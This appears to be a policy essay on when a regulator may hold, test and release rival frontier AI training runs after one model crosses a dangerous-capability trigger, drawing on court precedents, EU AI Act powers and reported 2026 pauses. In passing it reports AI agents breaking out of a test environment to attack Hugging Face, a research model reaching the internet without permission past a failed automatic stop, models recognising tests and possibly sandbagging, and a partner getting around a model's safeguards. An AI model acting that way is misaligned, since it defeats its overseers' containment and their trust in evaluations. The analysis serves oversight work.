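It is also easier to show by testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. Holden Karnofsky explains in a Carnegie Endowment primer that most practical tests are easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that does badly on basic biology questions probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, provided the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities, but a model that does well may not be able to either. B could therefore get the halt lifted quickly with a poor score, while a regulator that had to prove danger would need the slow and expensive tests.

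Reasonable suspicion is a much lower standard. American police can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but need stronger evidence to make an arrest. For B, the standard would require specific facts, such as similar compute and similar training on security tasks, but no test of B's model. The regulator can therefore meet it in time to order a test, which is its great advantage. But once A's model has crossed the trigger, nearly every frontier run is somewhat suspicious, and a long halt on those grounds would punish developers for facts that nobody had checked.

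Under a rebuttable presumption, the regulator defines a class of runs and treats each one as dangerous unless its developer shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the model, the training logs and the staff who understand them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil go further and argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

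Nobody can prove a model safe. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't serve as certificates of safety. If the law required certainty, no developer could ever rebut the presumption, and a temporary halt would become permanent.

A presumption can work if the law states how much doubt may remain, because B would then know in advance what evidence it had to produce. Suppose the chance that B's model has the capability starts at 50%. One clean result from the outside test lowers it to 17%, which is enough if the limit is 20%. A second clean result, if its errors are independent of the first, lowers it to 4%, which is enough if the limit is 4.8%.

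Under the last candidate, precaution without a probability, the regulator would halt a run whenever the harm could be catastrophic and science can't exclude it. Supporters can fairly point out that the probabilities in this field depend on assumptions nobody has checked, so a precise bar may give a false impression of rigour. But every untested frontier run would meet this standard, so the regulator would never know when to stop halting runs. The "cannot rule out" wording in developers' announcements has the same flaw. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site comes close to this standard, since it sets no level of evidence for pausing a class of runs.

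### What courts have required

Courts have dealt with similar questions about chemicals and medicines. The cases show how judges treat a regulator that acts on incomplete evidence, though they arose under particular statutes and don't bind an AI regulator elsewhere.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a rule that reduced the lead in petrol each year. The law let the agency regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies wanted proof of actual harm. A panel first ruled for the companies, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) records, but the full court threw out that ruling and reheard the case.

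The majority decided that the agency could act before harm occurred if it assessed the risk as significant. In the *Ethyl* opinion, Judge Skelly Wright acknowledged that regulators sometimes have to work with "little or no evidence at all". He reasoned that a small risk of a great harm can count as danger, much as a high M lowers the threshold in the decision rule. He also allowed the agency to combine many inconclusive studies instead of finding a decisive one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the dissenters disagreed with the majority on every main issue.

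Under this approach, a regulator could halt B's run on the combined evidence of A's crossing, B's compute and B's benchmark scores. But the comparison with lead additives makes the regulator's case look stronger than it is. Evidence about one company's additive applied to the others because lead is the same substance whoever sells it, whereas B's model may lack the capability that made A's model cross the trigger.

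Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court required more evidence in the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to lower the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It knew that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher exposures, but relied largely on assumptions about the risk at 10. The Court struck down the new limit. The lead opinion explained that "safe" doesn't mean free of all risk, so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk. In that opinion, three justices also put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though they didn't require scientific certainty.

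Under that last requirement, OSHA had to show only that there was probably a significant risk of a worker getting leukaemia, not that the worker would probably get it. Likewise, to halt an AI run, the regulator would not have to show that B's model was probably dangerous.

The Benzene test can still give a different answer from the decision rule. The run with a tenth of A's compute had a 13% chance of crossing if efficiency varies widely and a 0.02% chance if it varies little. If the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the wide figure is right, the overall chance is 0.4 × 13% + 0.6 × 0.02%, or 5.2%. That is just above the 4.8% bar, so the rule favours a halt. But there is a 60% chance that the risk is only 0.02%. If "significant" means at least 4.8%, the risk is therefore probably not significant, and the regulator would fail the Benzene test.

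A later decision about cotton dust is even closer to the case of an untested run. OSHA had strict dust limits for cotton textile mills, where the harm to workers was well documented, and had to decide whether the evidence also applied to cottonseed oil mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts agreed that cottonseed dust had some of the same biological activity as textile-mill dust. But in 1985 the government found too little evidence that lower limits would substantially reduce a significant risk in the cottonseed industry. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to protect the most susceptible workers and partly to collect the missing evidence. A regulator who followed that example would test B's model and monitor how B used it, but would not treat its resemblance to A's as sufficient reason to halt the run.

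In Europe's best-known case on precaution, the Council of the EU banned an antibiotic used in animal feed in case bacteria became resistant and the resistance spread to people. Its maker, Pfizer, sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected all its claims in 2002, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's decisions, quotes the court as saying that the EU did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach" founded on "mere conjecture". The EU first had to assess how probable and how serious the harm was.

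For B, that would mean a written assessment of what its run shares with A's, how likely it is to cross the trigger, and what would happen if it did. The estimate of likelihood could be rough. A regulator that wrote only "A crossed, so B might too" would probably lose, as would one that refused on principle to consider probability.

All these rulings concern public bodies with statutory powers. Developers who agreed on a standard among themselves would also have to comply with antitrust law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a formal agreement to pause as illegal without considering its justification. A court that did consider it might still reject it, as the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop would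 largely remove the problem, but sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

### Comparison with a tested model in EU rules

The EU already lets developers use tests of one model as evidence that another is safe, whereas halting an untested run would mean using them as evidence that it may be dangerous. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has passed a full assessment. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it can rely on the Opus result for them.

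The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, lists conditions for both models. The tested model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about how it works, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

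- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant quick benchmark, whether of general ability or of the hazardous skill. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

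Another copy, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds differences in architecture and in a model's tools and access. In both versions, the developer must leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the tested model later no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or give the new model the full assessment.

A regulator could also use the comparison in reverse, to infer danger. If A's model is dangerous and B's scores at least as high on general ability and on intrusion, with no known difference that would make it safer, B's model is probably dangerous too. Alaga and Schuett left "similar" undefined, but the Code's glossary helps define it in terms of what models can do, how they tend to behave, and what tools and access they have. The definition doesn't include compute, although a developer could use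 it as evidence.

In practice, the Code's version applies mostly within one company. It assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, but that it knows enough about another company's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A regulator comparing B with A would rarely have that much information before investigating.

It is reasonable to demand more evidence for clearing a model by comparison than for stopping one, because wrongly clearing a model (a miss) can do more harm than wrongly stopping one (a false alarm). If a miss is 20 times as harmful, a developer should be more than 95% sure that a model is safe before skipping the tests. A model that falls short of that threshold still needs testing, but the shortfall alone does not justify a regulator halting it for a year.

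The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and so needs extra scrutiny. *Article 52* lets the developer answer with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the European Commission has designated a model individually, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. That delay would be far too long for a developer whose run has been halted.

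A presumption based on compute also covers more models as training gets cheaper. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked for a fast way to contest the presumption. The Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, call for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. Compute is not yet a strong predictor of either when comparing frontier runs of similar size.

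### What the Commission needs before it restricts a model

The AI Act has no rule that one model's result stops another developer's training. It gives the Commission and its AI Office a series of powers over individual models:

1. Under *Article 90*, a panel of scientists can alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. It must give the facts and its reasons.
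2. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.
4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

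A's crossing, together with evidence that B's model was similar, could well give the scientists reason to suspect B's model. But their alert would only open an inquiry. The Commission can require B to reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This most naturally means an evaluation of B's model, since Article 92 refers to the model concerned.

Article 93 doesn't attach that phrase to its strongest measures. For restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, it requires only that action be "necessary and appropriate". It would be strange if a recall needed less evidence than an extra safeguard, and even if it did, the Pfizer ruling would still exclude conjecture. A cautious Commission would evaluate the model before using either power.

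Another gap in the article is that it mentions restricting a model's sale but not stopping a training run. To stop C halfway through pre-training, the Commission would probably have to argue that a halt counts as a way of reducing the risk, which would again require an evaluation. C could also offer a commitment, such as pausing until its next test, and the Commission could make it binding.

The Act's standard is therefore closest to run-by-run proof for restrictions and to reasonable suspicion for investigations. The Act was not designed for an emergency. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and the requests for documents and access would come first.

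### A class-wide halt or proof for each run

Those 20 days are the best argument for stopping a whole class of runs at once. If four rivals' models might be dangerous, testers can't examine them all thoroughly in a weekend. In the meantime a developer's unreleased model could do harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or someone could steal its weights, which no later finding would reverse. Stopping the whole class also sets each company back less than being stopped alone.

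Supporters of run-by-run proof can answer that most of the damage from a class-wide halt might fall on safe runs. If A only just crossed, each rival's finished model has roughly an even chance of being above the trigger, so about two of the four halts would be mistakes. Neither compute nor short hacking tests would reliably show which two. A class-wide halt also treats a developer that removed hazardous material from its training data the same as one that sought it out, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Karnofsky's commitments are meant to avoid this by requiring burdensome measures only for models that have the dangerous ability or are close to it.

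Much of this disagreement is about how long a stop lasts. The argument from testing time is strong in the first month, when nobody has looked at B's model, and weakens as results come in. The objection about poor measures of similarity is weak when the delay is a month but becomes strong if it lasts a year. So suspicion based on specific shared features should be enough to halt a run for a fixed period. To extend the halt, the regulator should need evidence from that run strong enough to meet the threshold set by H and M.

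If a developer refuses the test or supplies a weakened model, the burden of proof should shift to the developer, because otherwise it would gain by keeping the regulator ignorant. If the testers haven't finished, the regulator should have to justify each extension and show that testing is still making progress.

The case for a class-wide stop is also much weaker for E, whose run has barely begun, than for B. Even if E's finished model is as likely as B's to cross the trigger, halting E is less urgent. A rule that halts both on the same day because they planned similar compute does not account for this difference.

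The speed of testing would change this balance most. If independent testers could reliably measure intrusion skill in two days, there would be little reason to stop a class of runs for longer than that. If a sound test took six months, as a laboratory trial of how much a model helps novices might, the losses from a hold would be half those from a year's halt. The bars would then be about 11% and 2.4%, even if the hold prevented all the harm, and the regulator would have to rely much more on evidence from other developers' models.

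## Holding, testing and releasing other runs: a worked case

A short hold followed by a test gives the regulator a way between stopping every rival for a year and proving each run dangerous first. After A's crossing, it would take six steps:

1. Confirm the crossing. Repeat A's test, check whether testers saw the ability or only failed to rule it out, and estimate A's margin.
2. List the other runs by training compute, including finished models that their developers haven't released.
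3. Estimate the probability that each run is above the trigger, from its compute, its benchmark scores and anything it shares with A's run.
4. Hold every run above the lower bar, the probability that justifies a month's stop.
5. Test the held runs.
6. Halt those still above the upper bar, the probability that justifies a year's stop. Release the rest, each with a date for its next test.

The regulator can start the second and third steps while testers are still confirming A's result, because neither step stops anyone's training. This could save weeks, since OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed finding about Astra.

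The list is longer when efficiency varies more between models. If A only just crossed and the efficiency spread is wide (0.63 orders of magnitude), a run needs about 1.5% of A's compute to have a 2% chance of crossing. With a narrow spread (0.2 orders of magnitude), it needs about 26%.

### Four invented runs

Suppose A's model only just crossed the trigger and four other developers have the runs below. The bars are 2% and 20% if a miss is 4 times as bad as a year's halt, and 0.4% and 4.8% if it is 20 times as bad. As before, the outside test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. Where the table calls for a second clean test, its errors must be independent of the first test's errors.

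| Run | Chance now | After one more clean test | Bars of 2% and 20% | Bars of 0.4% and 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: A's compute, untested | 50% | 17% | Hold; release after one clean test | Hold; release after two clean tests |
| X: A's compute, one clean outside test | 17% | 4% | Release | Hold; release after one more clean test |
| Y: half of A's compute, untested, narrow spread | 14% | 3% | Hold; release after one clean test | Hold; release after one clean test |
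| Y, wide spread | 37% | 11% | Hold; release after one clean test | Hold; release after two clean tests |
| Z: a tenth of A's compute, untested, narrow spread | 0.02% | under 0.01% | Leave running | Leave running |
| Z, wide spread | 13% | 3% | Hold; release after one clean test | Hold; release after one clean test |

If the test flags a held run, the chance that its model is dangerous rises above 70%, and the regulator halts the run under either pair of bars.

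With the first pair of bars, X's 17% is too low for a year's halt but well above the bar for a month's hold, so a regulator could keep X stopped for one new test after another. Getting X below 2% would take two more clean tests. It seems better to use the lower bar only to decide which runs need a test, and the upper bar to decide which runs stay stopped afterwards. Testers can still give X a second, different test on a saved copy while training continues.

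The efficiency spread doesn't change how W and X are treated, but it does matter for Z. The regulator should hold Z if the spread is above about 0.34 at the 2% bar, or about 0.27 at the 0.4% bar. At either spread, a model one standard deviation above average performs roughly as if it had twice its compute. The spread also determines whether one clean test of Y is enough at the stricter bars and, if nobody can test Y, whether it faces a year's halt under the 20% bar.

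Nobody has measured the spread well for current frontier models. The wide figure comes from older models, and the narrow one is an assumption. A regulator who gives the wide figure a one-in-three chance of being right should put Z's chance at about 4.3%. Allowing for the dangerous models that the test would miss raises the lower bars to about 4% and 0.8%, so 4.3% is still just enough for a hold.

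The decision to leave Z alone under the narrow spread is also temporary. At the same 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute as before, Z's successor would reach a 0.4% chance after two and a half months and a 2% chance after about four. W and X need a new test within about a month.

### Evidence for releasing a run

An outside test should carry the most weight, provided the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. That means testing a version that doesn't refuse, under the same conditions as A's test, and doing some post-training first if the model is unfinished. Alaga and Schuett compare some tests of this kind to gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous to study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July after breaking out of a test environment, so the testers also need well-isolated computers.

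Even a thorough test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a 2025 model that recognised it was being tested about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Those tests examined its conduct, and Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. But a model that recognised a hacking test might also hold back and not show its full ability.

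Ordinary benchmark scores help testers catch a misleading failure. If W's model matches A's in programming and on hard general benchmarks but fails to break into the network, the testers should check for weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance before they believe the result. The failure is much easier to believe if the model's other scores are also clearly lower than those of A's model.

Training records can show how much of W's reinforcement learning involved security tasks, what training remains, and whether the testers had the latest version. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need to know how models were trained, although it considers details of compute and training too sensitive to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports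 that even METR's team has no access to model architecture. Testers under the same restriction might not learn how many parameters a model uses for each token, and would then have to estimate its compute from the chip logs.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming could be stricter than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. For W, that might mean a second test on different targets even after a score under the 20% bar. The regulator could also release a dangerous model from the hold if the developer made it safe to keep, with better security and limits on its use. The regulator should record which of the two grounds it accepted, because a model released for good security still has the ability and remains dangerous if someone steals it.

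### Test capacity and the order of testing

METR has six researchers inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Testing for one ability takes less work than an audit, but after a model crosses a trigger, several developers would need that test at the same time.

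If four held runs each need a month of testing and there is only one team, the runs wait one, two, three and four months, which adds up to ten months of stopped training. With two teams, the total falls to six. Delay also changes which runs the regulator should hold. If Z would wait three months for its result, the lower bar for holding it rises from 2% to about 6%.

The regulator should begin with the model that could do the most harm this month. W comes first if its model is finished and staff are already using it, then Y, and X's second test can follow. The regulator can give Z's model a few easy tasks early, because a model that fails those could leave the queue within days without a full test.

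Testers also need a right to see models before release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Amodei wants from Congress. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models, and the authorities could stop training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

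Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. That would leave time for two month-long tests in a row. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, about half of the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations. The developer could keep using the model for other work during either wait, so neither is a hold in the sense used here.

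### The pauses of 2026

No developer has publicly said that it stopped a run because a rival's model crossed a trigger. The 2026 pauses concerned the pausing developer's own models.

OpenAI paused some work on Astra on 7 August after its own tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra.

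Astra had no part in that attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. This means OpenAI stopped much of its development partly because of what other models had done, which resembles the inference from A to its rivals. But OpenAI was reasoning about its own models and research systems, which it knew far better than a regulator would know W's.

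OpenAI also restarted work in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller runs and tests. After the attack, OpenAI had stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and it reviewed each of these workloads before it resumed.

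The next pause began after a research model reached an outside chatbot without permission on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person began to review it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. By then it had used AI agents to attack its research systems and had repaired the weaknesses they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI based the decision on its own judgment that its improved containment was good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to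 the separate flaws they found in their summer trial.

Anthropic's delay to pre-training had no trigger model. Lotz reported Amodei as saying that the delay was proactive and followed no security incident. Anthropic will also decide when its safety work is sufficient. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. He still believes Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus had disclosed a delay in October and a false statement there carries legal risk.

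The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, but this case too concerned the developer's own model. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted both models on 12 June. A partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. The order restricted access to finished models and did not stop a training run.

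That month OpenAI complied with a similar government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. NDTV Profit treats this as part of the disruption from the Fable case, which makes it the nearest thing in 2026 to one developer's result restricting another developer, though it affected only a release.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met its Critical threshold, which gave rivals a clear occasion to stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. Anthropic had argued in June that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to competitors that continued. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable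 pause for frontier AI* noted that there were no agreed thresholds for a joint pause and no body with the standing to call one.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

Released runs that later turn out to be above the trigger can be a sign that the regulator's assumptions were wrong. Some will turn up even if the regulator does everything right, because a run may be released with a 17% chance of being above the trigger. If the regulator releases 12 such runs over the years, each after a different crossing, it should expect about two to be above the trigger. Five or more would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, and would suggest that the tests were weaker or the developers less honest than the regulator had assumed.

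To count these cases fairly, the regulator has to keep a copy of each model as it was on the day of release. W's model might cross the trigger in March because it was trained further after a correct release in January. But if better testers find the ability in the January copy, the release was a mistake.

The opposite sign is that held runs nearly all test clean. This is expected for small runs like Z, since ten of them would all test clean about 20% of the time even with the wide spread. For ten runs like W, each held after a different crossing, the test should flag about four and has only a 0.4% chance of flagging none. If it flagged none, the regulator would be holding too many runs or using a test that misses too much.

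Ten clean results after a single crossing prove much less. If A and ten rivals all used the same compute and A only just crossed, there is a one-in-eleven chance that A's model is the best of the group. In that case, all ten rivals would really be below the trigger, and the holds would still have been reasonable on the evidence available.

The regulator can check whether the test is at fault by submitting A's model under another name. If the testers miss the ability, the other models' negative results are poor grounds for releasing any run, and the regulator should fix the test before lifting the holds.
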